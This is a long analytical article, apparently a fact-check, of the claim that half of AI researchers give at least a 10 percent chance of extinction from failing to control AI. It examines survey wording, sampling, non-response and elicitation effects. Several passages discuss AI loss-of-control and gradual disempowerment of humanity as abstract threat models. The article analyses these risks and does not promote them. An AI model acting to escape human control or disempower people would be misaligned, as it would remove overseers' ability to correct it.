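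In their abstract, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues combine the four questions and report that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. These figures are the lowest and highest shares across the four questions, not a margin of error. A journalist could choose the more or less alarming figure without misquoting the paper.

The paper's abstract uses "at least" 10 percent, but its section on extinction uses "greater than" 10 percent for the same shares of respondents. Only "at least" can be right for the control question, because the median answer was 10 percent. If 51 percent of the 661 respondents had answered more than 10 percent, the median would have been higher. The difference matters because so many people choose round numbers, and those who answered exactly 10 percent count only under "at least."

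Many respondents were both hopeful and worried. In 2023, 68 percent thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Among the pessimists, 59 percent gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5 percent chance. The worried half in Harris's sentence would therefore include many researchers who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

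The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in October 2025, so the results of both surveys have now been peer reviewed, as the 2022 results had not been when Harris cited them. Peer review is some assurance that the authors counted and reported the answers properly, despite the slip over "at least". It doesn't show that the researchers' guesses about the future are correct, and the authors caution that AI experts are not experts in forecasting. They name Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as their funders. Both also fund work on reducing AI risk, which may make some readers suspicious, but the questions and anonymised data are public, so readers can check the numbers.

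AI Impacts also ran a 2024 survey, but was slow to publish it. Grace wrote on 31 October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", and that post was still the newest in the AI Impacts blog's feed on 16 April 2026. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) is a forecasting market on the next survey's median. In March 2026, its creator was waiting for the results and planned to extend the deadline.

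Meanwhile, people have continued to use the 2023 answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, used the general extinction question as its benchmark for AI researchers' views. The audience's median before the event was around 50 percent, compared with 5 percent for the researchers. The comparison is uneven because the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and the researchers had answered more than two years earlier, before much of the progress that the audience had seen.

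## What outcome the respondents were asked about

Harris's sentence differs from the control question mainly in the outcome. He said "humans go extinct", but respondents were asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The Center for Humane Technology also wrote "go extinct" on its podcast page and left out disempowerment, so this wasn't a slip of the tongue.

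Harris and AI Impacts described the cause in nearly the same words. Harris said "our inability to control AI", and AI Impacts wrote of human inability to control "future advanced AI systems". Leaving out "future advanced" matters a little, because the talk was about ChatGPT and Snapchat's chatbot, and a listener could take "AI" to mean those products. "Control" also has a looser meaning in the talk. Harris spent much of his time on companies racing to release products, so his audience may have thought he meant a failure to regulate companies, while the survey's wording refers to control of the systems themselves.

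Neither version gives a time limit.

### Extinction and disempowerment

The word "similarly" means that a loss of power counts only if it is about as permanent and severe as extinction. The question doesn't describe such a loss, so respondents had to decide for themselves what would qualify.

Human extinction plainly counts as the outcome respondents were asked about, and Harris's wording describes it correctly. Most respondents would presumably also count machines permanently ruling humanity, but humans would not be extinct in that case, and more people might be alive than today.

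It is harder to say how respondents would classify a future in which AI systems run the companies, governments and armies, while people live in health and comfort but vote in elections that change nothing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a related worry from *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, about social systems "each individually moving away from human influence and control". A respondent who measures severity by lost power would include this future, while one who measures it by suffering would leave it out and might even call it "extremely good" in the overall-impact question. It may also fall outside the control question, which asks about outcomes caused by an inability to control AI, because people who hand over decisions one at a time for convenience aren't obviously unable to control it.

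AI Impacts chose the broad wording deliberately. Grace said in 2025 that her group was interested in scenarios that are "effectively the end of humanity", including ones with survivors. She acknowledged that, as a result, nobody can tell how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction. She added that there is some evidence the fraction is low. Some respondents mentioned other risks in their written comments, and anecdotally, AI researchers often seem more concerned about issues other than extinction.

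This evidence is thin, since Grace gives no count of the comments. Another part of the 2023 survey is weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked higher for extreme concern than AI systems with the wrong goals that "reduce the role of humans in making decisions". But a reduced role is much milder than permanent disempowerment, and respondents could be concerned about a scenario because they thought it likely or because they thought it terrible.

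The median answer was exactly 10 percent, so Harris's "half" could be wrong if respondents assigned even a small part of their answers to disempowerment. His sentence is true of someone who answered 10 percent only if that person put all 10 points on extinction, rather than, say, 9 on extinction and 1 on disempowerment. By one reader's count of the published answers, 62 of the 162 respondents gave 20 percent or more. If, hypothetically, everyone had divided their answer evenly between the two outcomes, only those 62, or 38 percent, would have put at least 10 percent on extinction.

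In 2022, a separate study by Karger and colleagues asked several groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, without including disempowerment. Grace and colleagues report that the median answer was 3 percent for AI experts and 0.38 percent for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. These figures are lower than the survey's, but we can't tell how much of the difference comes from leaving out disempowerment. The study's question also had a deadline, it had far fewer participants, and the confidence interval for the AI experts' median runs from about 0.5 to 10 percent.

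There is a decent case for treating extinction and a permanent loss of human power alike, and Grace says the distinction is unimportant for many purposes. If humanity loses its power permanently, later generations can't correct the mistake, which is also a large part of what makes extinction so bad. The precautions overlap too. A laboratory that can't keep control of a system shouldn't build it, whichever outcome would follow, and a senator deciding whether to require safety tests doesn't need to know exactly how the risk divides between the two.

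The case against "extinct" is that it is more specific than what the researchers said. Grace warns that the simplification can mislead, partly because "extinction" may suggest different causes from "disempowerment". A listener who hears "extinct" might picture an engineered virus, decide that no virus could reach everybody, and dismiss the claim, whereas "disempowered" might make them think of economies and armies that no longer need people. Harris's analogy of an aeroplane crash makes this worse, because it leaves out the possibility that people survive but permanently lose control over their future.

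For a public talk, the case against the word "extinction" seems stronger. Treating extinction and disempowerment as equally bad is a moral judgement, and many people would prefer a comfortable life without influence to death. Harris didn't tell his listeners that he was making this judgement for them.

Other sources have also described a broader set of outcomes as extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, yet it reports a mean of 14.4 percent from the 2023 survey as "extinction risk". Chivers (2026) is headlined *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, but its summary quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

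### No deadline

The control question sets no time limit on when loss of control might lead to one of these outcomes, so a researcher who feared it within ten years and one who feared it in three centuries could both answer 10 percent. The aeroplane comparison obscures this because a flight lasts only hours.

A claim with a deadline is much more informative than one without. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). If spread evenly, a 10 percent risk is about 1 in 95 each year over a decade, or about 1 in 950 each year over a century. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is spread evenly, but a government would still have good reason to treat the two risks differently.

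In 2023, AI Impacts tried adding a 100-year limit to the general extinction question, which made surprisingly little difference. The median stayed at 5 percent, and the mean was 14.4 percent instead of 16.2. Taken at face value, these means imply that the researchers placed nearly nine tenths of the risk within a century. This fits their forecast of even odds that machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. AI Impacts has since published its 2024 survey as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

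The missing deadline is therefore a smaller problem than the missing mention of disempowerment, provided that listeners have the next century in mind. An audience worried about ChatGPT was probably thinking of the next decade or two, and the 100-year result doesn't show how much of the risk falls in that period. AI Impacts also didn't put a time limit on the control question, and Harris's "half" might not hold with one. On the general question, the share who gave at least 10 percent was six points lower with the limit. A similar drop on the control question would take the share from 51 percent to about 45.

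One difference between the aeroplane analogy and the control question favours Harris. The engineers in his analogy estimate the danger if you get on the plane. The control question has no such condition, so respondents who doubted that anyone would ever build an advanced AI should have given lower estimates than they would have if told to assume that someone does.

### Why the narrower danger got the higher number

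Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths to catastrophe: people turn a very powerful AI into a weapon, or they lose control of it. The general extinction question covers both paths and any others. The control question covers only the second. For any one person, then,

P(any AI cause) = P(loss of control) + P(all other AI causes).

The last term can't be negative, so a consistent person never gives loss of control a higher probability than AI causes in general. Someone who puts 4 percent on loss of control and 2 percent on all other AI causes should answer 6 percent to the general question. Yet the 2022 median was twice as high for the loss-of-control question as for the general one. This inconsistency is called the conjunction problem because the narrower event requires two things, that the disaster happens and that it happens through loss of control.

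AI Impacts offers two explanations. The first is that the difference is noise. Different people answered the two questions, and the group that got the question about control may by chance have included more worried people.

The second is the representativeness heuristic, which means judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture. This can make a specific story seem more likely than a general one that includes it. In an experiment from the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the coming year. They asked another group about a flood of that size caused by an earthquake in California. The second group gave higher estimates, even though any such flood in California would also be a flood in North America. Losing control of AI is a familiar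 story from films and books, while the phrase "future AI advances" doesn't bring a particular story to mind.

The 2023 survey is a good test of whether the first result was noise. The control question again had the 10 percent median, whereas if the first result had been a fluke, that question would have been about as likely to come out lower as higher the second time.

The means are a better test than the medians. In 2022 the mean was 20.5 percent for the control question and 15.7 percent for the general one. Given the spread of answers, two groups with identical views would differ by at least that much about 8 percent of the time, so chance was a reasonable explanation. In 2023 the means were 19.4 and 16.2 percent. The gap is smaller, but the groups were so much larger that chance would produce a gap of at least that size less than 1 percent of the time. Consistent groups should also have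 given a lower answer to the control question than to the general one, which makes chance even less likely as an explanation. The four-point gap in the share who gave at least 10 percent is less conclusive on its own.

Noise may have exaggerated the first result, but it probably doesn't explain the pattern. The 100-year version of the question offers some support for representativeness as the explanation. That version is also narrower than the general question, but its answers were lower, as logic requires. Respondents seem to have accounted for the narrower wording when it added a time limit, but not when it described a scenario.

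A third possible explanation, which AI Impacts doesn't mention, is that some respondents misread the control question. It is awkwardly worded, and they may have taken it to ask how likely extinction would be *if* people could not control advanced AI. That probability should be higher. AI Impacts could distinguish between these explanations by asking the same people both questions, or by asking them to divide the total risk among loss of control, misuse and other causes.

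### The choice of the higher figure

The conjunction problem doesn't show which median is wrong. The question about control may have inflated its answers by offering a vivid story, or the general question may have lowered its answers because people asked about "AI advances" didn't think of all the ways things could go wrong. Taken at face value, the two medians don't form one coherent opinion. Harris's audience heard only the 10 percent figure and had no way of knowing that the same survey had produced a median of 5 percent for a broader danger.

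None of this shows that Harris meant to deceive anyone. But the lower figure was easy to find, because Grace's summary, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, prominently reported the 5 percent median for extremely bad outcomes. The general extinction question also suited the talk better than the control question, because only the general question covers the misuse that Harris and Raskin described.

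Advocates can choose differently, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) shows. It proposes a treaty to halt the race, a far more drastic remedy than anything in the talk, so a frightening statistic would have helped its case. Yet it cited the lowest of the four shares from the 2023 survey, the 38 percent who gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. It also kept the phrase "(e.g., human extinction)" and stated the condition that AI able to outperform people at all tasks is developed.

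The higher number added little to Harris's argument, because nobody should board a plane if half of its engineers see a 5 percent chance of a crash, either.

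## Whether the respondents speak for AI researchers

Harris attributed his figure to "AI researchers" and compared them to the engineers who build an aeroplane. AI Impacts had surveyed only researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, and about five in six of them didn't answer. So even a perfect description of the control question could mislead people about the field, because those researchers may differ from others in AI, or those who answered may differ from those who didn't.

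### Authors at two conferences

Anyone who wrote or co-wrote a paper at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 could be invited. Grace and colleagues explain that half of the email addresses went to the other survey team, so AI Impacts contacted only about half of the authors it could have reached. Some of these authors were professors or senior staff at large companies, and others were students.

In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt objects to the inclusion of students and to the use of only two conferences in a field with hundreds of thousands of researchers. The objection about students is weak. Students do much of the work behind machine-learning papers, and anyone who publishes at NeurIPS is an AI researcher by any ordinary definition. Their presence would matter if they were far more worried than their seniors,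 but seniority made little difference in the 2023 survey. Of all participants, 58 percent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 59 percent of those whose work had at least 1,000 citations and 56 percent of those with at least 10,000. The lowest figure, 48 percent, came from people with 20 years or more in their current field.

Surveying only two conferences is a more serious problem. Researchers in computer vision, language and robotics have their own conferences, and many of the engineers who build commercial AI systems publish nothing. Those engineers are the closest match to the people in Harris's comparison, and a survey of conference authors misses most of them.

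Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face (not the Melanie Mitchell who answered Senator Murphy), pointed out in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the 2023 survey left out the main AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES. Her point applies at least as well to the 2022 survey, for which AI Impacts used a third as many venues. Many people in AI ethics think extinction already gets too much attention, so including them would probably have lowered the numbers. The effect would probably have been small, though, because they are few compared with the thousands who publish at NeurIPS.

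The 2023 survey covered a wider range of venues, and the medians for both extinction questions stayed the same, which is somewhat reassuring. Grace and colleagues' detailed comparison of venues is less useful here because it covers only when respondents expected AI to reach various milestones. Researchers from the old and new venues could agree about when a machine will fold laundry and still disagree about extinction.

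A survey in a neighbouring field provides some limited evidence. In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked people who published at computational linguistics conferences whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 36 percent agreed. Only 327 of a target population of 6,323 took part, and calling a catastrophe plausible is not the same as giving it a 10 percent chance. Still, the result suggests that serious worry extends beyond the two conferences, though it remains a minority view in some places.

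### The "4 percent response rate"

Some people who checked the ten percent claim wrongly treated 4 percent as the control question's response rate. They divided the 162 people who answered the question by the 4,271 whom AI Impacts contacted, which gives 3.8 percent.

The other 4,109 people fall into two groups. About 3,533 never took the survey, and their absence could bias the result because their reasons for staying away may be connected with their opinions. The remaining 576 took the survey, but most never saw the question because participants were randomly selected to receive it. Random selection could favour the worried or the unworried only by chance.

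The 2023 survey shows how little the 4 percent figure means. Calculated the same way, the "response rate" that year was 3.6 percent for the control question and 7.2 percent for the general extinction question. AI Impacts had sent the same emails to the same people, but the general question got twice as many answers because the computer gave it to twice as many participants.

Weiss-Blatt correctly wrote that 17 percent responded to the survey and that a much smaller percentage "were asked to respond" to the extinction questions. The relevant response rate is therefore about 17 percent. That is slightly high for a question near the end, since only 536 people, or 13 percent of those contacted, finished the survey. A 2025 University College London survey of AI researchers did have an actual response rate of 4 percent, as Grace points out.

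### What the small subset costs

The random draw has a price, which is precision. If half of a large group holds some opinion and 162 randomly chosen members answer, the share in the sample will usually land near 50 percent without hitting it exactly. The standard formula for a 95 percent margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n),

where p is the share and n is the number of answers. With p at one half and n at 162, the margin is 7.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 42 to 58 percent. Had all 738 respondents answered, it would have been 3.6 points. AI Impacts roughly doubled its margin on this question in exchange for being able to ask many others.

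The size of the whole field hardly matters to this calculation. A random sample of 1,000 voters is about as accurate for a country of 300 million as for a city of one million. Weiss-Blatt calls it "quite a stretch" to turn 81 people into half of all AI researchers, but pollsters routinely generalize from a much smaller share of a population. To do so they need a random sample, and the 162 respondents are a random sample only of people who were willing to take the survey and continue to that point.

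In 2023, 51 percent of 661 people gave at least 10 percent on the control question. The larger sample narrows the interval to about 47 to 55 percent, but the share could still be above or below one half, even without accounting for the people who didn't reply.

### How far non-response could move the result

With no information about the people who didn't take the 2022 survey, the share of all 4,271 people who would have given 10 percent or more could be anywhere from about 9 percent to about 91 percent, a range so wide that it is nearly useless. This assumes that the 162 are a fair sample of the 738 respondents, so that about 369 of the 738 would have given 10 percent or more. If every non-respondent would have given less, the share would be 369 out of 4,271, or about 9 percent. If every non-respondent would have given 10 percent or more, it would be 3,902 out of 4,271, or about 91 percent.

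A much higher response rate would help less than people tend to think. A commenter called lilly, responding to Grace's (2024) presentation of the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that a response rate below about 70 percent generally raises concerns about bias, and that some leading medical journals ask for more than 60 percent. But if 60 percent responded and half of them were worried, the same arithmetic would put the worried share of everyone invited anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. Good surveys aren't reported as ranges that wide because, like every survey with refusals, they rely on some judgement about how different the missing people are likely to be.

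Paul Christiano, replying to lilly, asked for that judgement in numbers. The useful number is how many times as likely worried researchers were to respond as other researchers. "Worried" here means putting the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more. If half of the respondents are worried, and worried researchers were r times as likely to respond, the true share of worried researchers is 1 / (1 + r). The table applies this formula to a survey with a 17 percent response rate.

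| Worried researchers' likelihood of answering, compared with others | Response rate, worried | Response rate, others | True share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds as likely | 14% | 22% | 60% |
| Equally likely | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 22% | 14% | 40% |
| Twice as likely | 26% | 13% | 33% |
| 3 times as likely | 35% | 12% | 25% |

Christiano thought it implausible that response rates differed by a factor of three between researchers with different opinions. He would have been "pretty surprised" by a factor of two, given that the invitation described the survey as being about progress in AI. The largest demographic differences in the 2023 response rates were around a factor of 1.5, which he took as a reasonable guide to the size of any difference by opinion. He estimated that a reported 40 percent might really be 30 or 50 percent. The same factor would put Harris's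 "half" between 40 and 60 percent.

This is a guess by someone who works on AI safety, and he said he had little to base it on, but it seems about right. Researchers ignore emails because they are busy, because the message looks like spam or because $50 isn't worth the trouble. A factor of three would require opinions about the distant risks of AI to outweigh all these reasons for people who mostly hadn't thought much about the subject.

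A much smaller difference in response rates would make "half" wrong. In 2023, 51 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 percent, so the true share would be below one half if worried researchers were just 5 percent more likely to answer than others. No survey of this kind can rule that out. For the true share to be as low as 20 percent, worried researchers would have to be more than four times as likely to answer.

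### What is known about the people who answered in 2022

There is little evidence from the 2022 survey on whether its respondents were representative. In a discussion under AI Impacts' March 2023 post, one of the organisers wrote that the invitation had been "very ambiguous" and did not mention AGI, risk or timelines. People alarmed by AI therefore had no obvious reason to be keener than others to take the survey, unless they recognised it.

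The organisers also offered most people $50 for about 15 minutes' work. They hoped money would be a stronger motive than the wish to express an opinion. But the same organiser doubted the payment had made much difference to the response rate, and said it had probably failed to reduce bias.

Drop-out is a weakness of the 2022 survey. About 27 percent of the people who started it didn't finish, and the extinction questions came near the end. If all 202 of them would have given low answers, a share of one half among those who finished would fall to 36 percent of everyone who started. If all of them would have given high answers, it would rise to 64 percent. The extinction questions probably didn't drive people away, because the 2023 survey asked almost the same questions and only 5 percent of participants left early. That makes the extreme cases unlikely, but it doesn't explain why so many people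 quit in 2022.

Nobody seems to have compared the people who responded to the 2022 survey with those who didn't. In a comment on *2022 AI expert survey results* (Stein-Perlman, 2022), Markus Anderljung, who had worked on the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, asked about self-selection. He was told that the team didn't think it had data on this. Anderljung suggested looking up non-respondents' demographic details, as his own team had. AI Impacts had looked up these details for its 2016 survey and found no large differences, and it looked them up again in 2023.

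### The better evidence from 2023

The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts also offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another. This time the paid group had a substantially higher response rate, so the team offered everyone the $50. It is not clear why payment mattered in 2023 if it hadn't in 2022. Grace also told lilly that she had tried offering $100 and that, if anything, this had lowered the response rate.

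Early departures leave less room for bias in the 2023 survey. Besides the 5 percent who left partway, 492 people, or 15 percent of everyone who opened the survey, answered nothing. According to Grace, they could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Even on the extreme assumption that all of them left because they found the danger absurd, counting them would lower the figure on the control question from 51 percent to about 43 percent, which is still a large minority.

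The team then looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. It found these differences:

- People working in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
- Women were 66 percent as common, though they made up only about one in ten of either group.
- Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average person contacted.
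- People in Asia were 84 percent as likely.

Correcting most of these gaps would hardly change the results. Industry and academic researchers both had a median of 5 percent on the extinction questions. Women expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad, but there were too few of them to shift the total much. Participants who had studied in Asia as undergraduates had a median of 10 percent, against 5 percent for those from Europe and North America, so a survey with more of them would probably have found slightly more concern. The critics mostly suspect that the survey overstates concern.

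Gender, employer and region mostly have little connection with how people answer, which is why correcting for them changes the results so little. A good match on those traits therefore reveals little about whether respondents and non-respondents hold similar opinions. For example, if one of two professors of the same age at the same university is worried and the other isn't, this comparison can't detect that only the worried one replied.

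Comparing respondents by their interest in the subject is a more direct test. AI Impacts asked participants how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3 percent chose "a great deal", which the questionnaire explained as a particular interest. Those who chose "a little" or "very little", which meant at most that the subject had come up in conversation a few times, had a median of 5 percent across the three versions of the extinction question, the same as the full sample. Grace argues that somebody who has barely considered a topic is unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because of it. This is her best argument, and after it the idea that activists produced the 5 percent median is very hard to believe.

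This evidence gives less support to the ten percent claim. Harris used the control question and a threshold of 10 percent. The less interested people had a median of 5 percent across the three versions, so well under half of them could have given 10 percent or more. People who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" had a median of 9 percent, so the more interested people were also more worried. If they were also more likely to take part, the true share at 10 percent or above is lower than the survey's, though perhaps only a little.

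One table in the paper makes the link between interest and worry look much stronger, but it should be treated with caution because it conflicts with another table in the same appendix. In the first table, 71 percent of the people who had thought a lot gave more than a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, against 34 percent of those who had thought little. The other table gives a median of 5 percent on that question for people who had "thought more", which means at least half of them answered 5 percent or less, so 71 percent can't have answered more than 10. Unless the two tables divide the participants differently, one of them is wrong.

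### Self-selection and the organisers' reputation

The critics can point to people who stayed away because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer because many of them seemed to him to come from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, complaining to Scientific American of "baseless speculation about human extinction". Because van Erven's answers are in the data, his objection did not bias the sample in the way that refusals like Dietterich's can.

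Margaret Mitchell also ignored her invitation, in her case because she doesn't usually answer strangers who email her asking for more work. She suspected that this would tilt the survey towards junior people and those keen to have their voices heard. The citation figures support her suspicion about junior people, but the tilt seems to have done little harm, because senior and junior researchers gave similar answers.

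Grace concedes some self-selection on both sides. People in AI safety were probably more likely to take part, and a handful wrote to check that colleagues had received their invitations. She uses the 10.3 percent of respondents with a particular interest in the subject as a rough upper limit on their number. If all of them gave at least 10 percent on the control question, removing them would lower the 2023 share from 51 percent to about 45. On the other side, she knew of a few people who had refused because of their views. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they hadn't taken part, and of the twelve who did, two mentioned consequences they expected from such research. Twelve out of tens of thousands is too few to learn much from.

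The vague invitation would not have prevented a skewed response if people recognised the sender. AI Impacts had ties to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation known for arguing that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and Anderljung noticed that the 2022 survey displayed MIRI's logo fairly prominently. Researchers who were worried about AI might therefore have been more likely to respond than those who were not.

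Grace replies that she varied the logos on the 2022 invitations, with versions including MIRI's, AI Impacts', Oxford's and none, and that every version had a response rate of 8 or 9 percent before reminders. She adds that the 2016 survey, when MIRI and AI Impacts were less well known, had the same 5 percent median for extremely bad outcomes and a somewhat higher response rate. In 2024 only four participants mentioned her by name in their comments.

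The 2016 result is good evidence, but the logo trial isn't. Grace says it was not a careful experiment, since she changed other parts of the invitation at the same time and favoured whichever versions seemed promising. A more basic problem is that she compared response rates, not answers. If MIRI's logo attracted ten worried researchers and put off ten unworried ones, the response rate would stay the same while the results became more alarming. Comparing the answers of people who saw different logos would have been a better test, even with such messy data.

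### Funding

Weiss-Blatt makes the broader charge that AI Impacts gets its money and staff from people who already believe AI may end humanity, and compares the team to an anti-vaccine activist studying vaccine safety. Techdirt lists MIRI as the group's fiscal sponsor, meaning it handles donations earmarked for AI Impacts. It also names funders with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and counts AI among the main threats to humanity. The charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX pledged up to $250,000 for the 2022 survey but went bankrupt before paying. Weinstein-Raun had spent years at MIRI, and Grace has written that AI "seems decently likely to literally destroy humanity".

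Readers should know about these ties. Grace responds that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder. She adds that much of what she raises for the survey goes to participants to reduce bias, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on that and then slant the results. She told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs were "more all over the place than people think".

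None of this proves that the team was neutral, and her first answer is weaker than she makes it sound. Even if the money was easy to get, it came from one community, and researchers who share their funders' beliefs don't need pressure to ask their funders' questions. But the comparison with an anti-vaccine activist fails in an important respect, because such an activist would be judging the vaccines personally, whereas Grace's team reported the judgements of other people, whom it chose by a public rule and a random draw. Weiss-Blatt could also analyse the published answers herself, which critics can rarely do with rigged research.

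The funders' concerns could more easily have influenced the choice and wording of the questions. Dietterich objected that for some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task, and said that almost any result from those questions could support alarming conclusions. The overall-impact question does include that assumption, but the control question does not.

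The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues offers a partial check. They got answers from 524 of the 2,652 people they contacted (20 percent), and their median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent, less than half of AI Impacts' figure. A critic could fairly cite this as a sign that AI Impacts attracts worried people. The gap could also come from the changed wording, or from a modest number of people choosing 1 or 2 percent where others would choose 5. To settle it, the two teams would have had to send identical questions to randomly divided halves of the same list.

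## What a stated 10 percent chance means

In September 2026, Axios reported an online panic over a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic. Millions of people had just learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction, and Axios wrote that those odds were chilling if taken at face value. Harris also took his figure at face value. He told his audience what researchers "believe", but AI Impacts had only the number each of them had entered in a survey.

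People usually check whether someone really holds a 10 percent belief with a bet or a track record. Someone who thinks an event has a 10 percent chance should be willing to pay a little under $1 for a ticket that pays $10 if it happens. And about one in ten of the events a good forecaster calls 10 percent likely should happen. Neither check works for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the bet and humanity can die out only once. The remaining evidence is indirect, such as whether people give a similar number when the question is reworded and whether they have been right about other things.

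### Percentages and odds

The evidence most awkward for the ten percent claim comes from the 2023 report by Ezra Karger and colleagues on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Besides the contestants, the team surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked to answer in percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5 percent for human extinction from any cause by 2100, and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI.

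The team then surveyed the same sample again with two changes. It first showed people ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million. The median for AI fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than in the first survey.

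The team changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. People asked for a percentage tend to give a whole number between 1 and 99, while they mostly see "1 in X" odds when reading about lotteries. The examples may have mattered more. The medians fell just beyond the example odds of a newborn becoming president, which suggests that people chose a number near one they had just read.

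The lower answers aren't necessarily more accurate. The graduates' median of 1 in 15 million covered all causes, including asteroids and volcanoes. By Hadshar's account of the tournament, the superforecasters put the risk from natural causes alone at 0.0043 percent by 2100, or about 1 in 23,000. If they were even roughly right, the graduates' second estimate was far too low.

Grace doubts that AI researchers who write 5 percent also mean something tiny. Someone whose real guess was 0.0001 percent but who felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, and she finds it hard to see why they would write 5. Many respondents gave much higher numbers, and it would be strange if those who wrote 10 meant less than 2, or if those who wrote 50 meant something minuscule. She adds that, to her knowledge, researchers have observed the effect only once, and that answers given after such prompting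 may be no more reliable than ordinary ones.

Her first argument is weaker than it looks, because the graduates did answer 5 percent, and as a group they abandoned that answer when the format changed. Her argument from high answers is better, and it matters more for Harris's claim, which was about people who answered 10 percent or more. Someone who answers 30 percent presumably doesn't believe the chance is one in a million. Grace also argues that if the lower numbers were right, people who had thought hard about AI's effects should have cut their estimates, and they hadn't. But Grace and colleagues concede that people may think a lot about a subject because it already worries them.

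Their paper acknowledges that a similar effect might apply to AI researchers, though expertise and training in mathematics may reduce it. That seems right, but a factor of 600,000 could shrink a great deal and still be large. Also, only about one respondent in ten had taken a particular interest in the subject, and people without a settled view are probably the easiest to sway.

A post from the Forecasting Research Institute, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, describes a "Heisenberg effect" in forecasting. People usually treat a very small probability as zero, but treat it as much bigger than it is when asked to think about it. Asking researchers about extinction could have the same effect. AI Impacts could easily test for this by giving a random half of its next participants a "1 in X" box, with no examples, in place of the percentage box.

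### What forecasters said when they had months

Grace and colleagues estimate that the 2023 survey took a median of 16 minutes, so respondents may have spent less than a minute on an extinction question. The tournament's 169 superforecasters and experts had from June to October 2022 to make their forecasts. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could revise their numbers. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers rewarded people for correctly predicting the other forecasters' answers.

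The tournament also had stricter definitions. "Extinction" meant that AI had left fewer than 5,000 people alive, and "catastrophe" meant that it had killed more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. Hadshar gives these medians:

| Outcome caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
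| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The AI experts' 3 percent is well below Harris's figure, and they were not a complacent group. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts, across all fields, had been to an effective altruism meetup. But an AI that ruled over billions of living humans would count in the control question and not in the tournament's extinction question. The AI experts' figure for catastrophe is also not reassuring. A careful speaker could have said that half of a small group of AI experts saw a 12 percent or greater chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity this century.

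Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that specialists and superforecasters argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither group changed the other's views much. If informed people can still differ by almost a factor of eight after that much discussion, a number typed in under a minute can't be precise.

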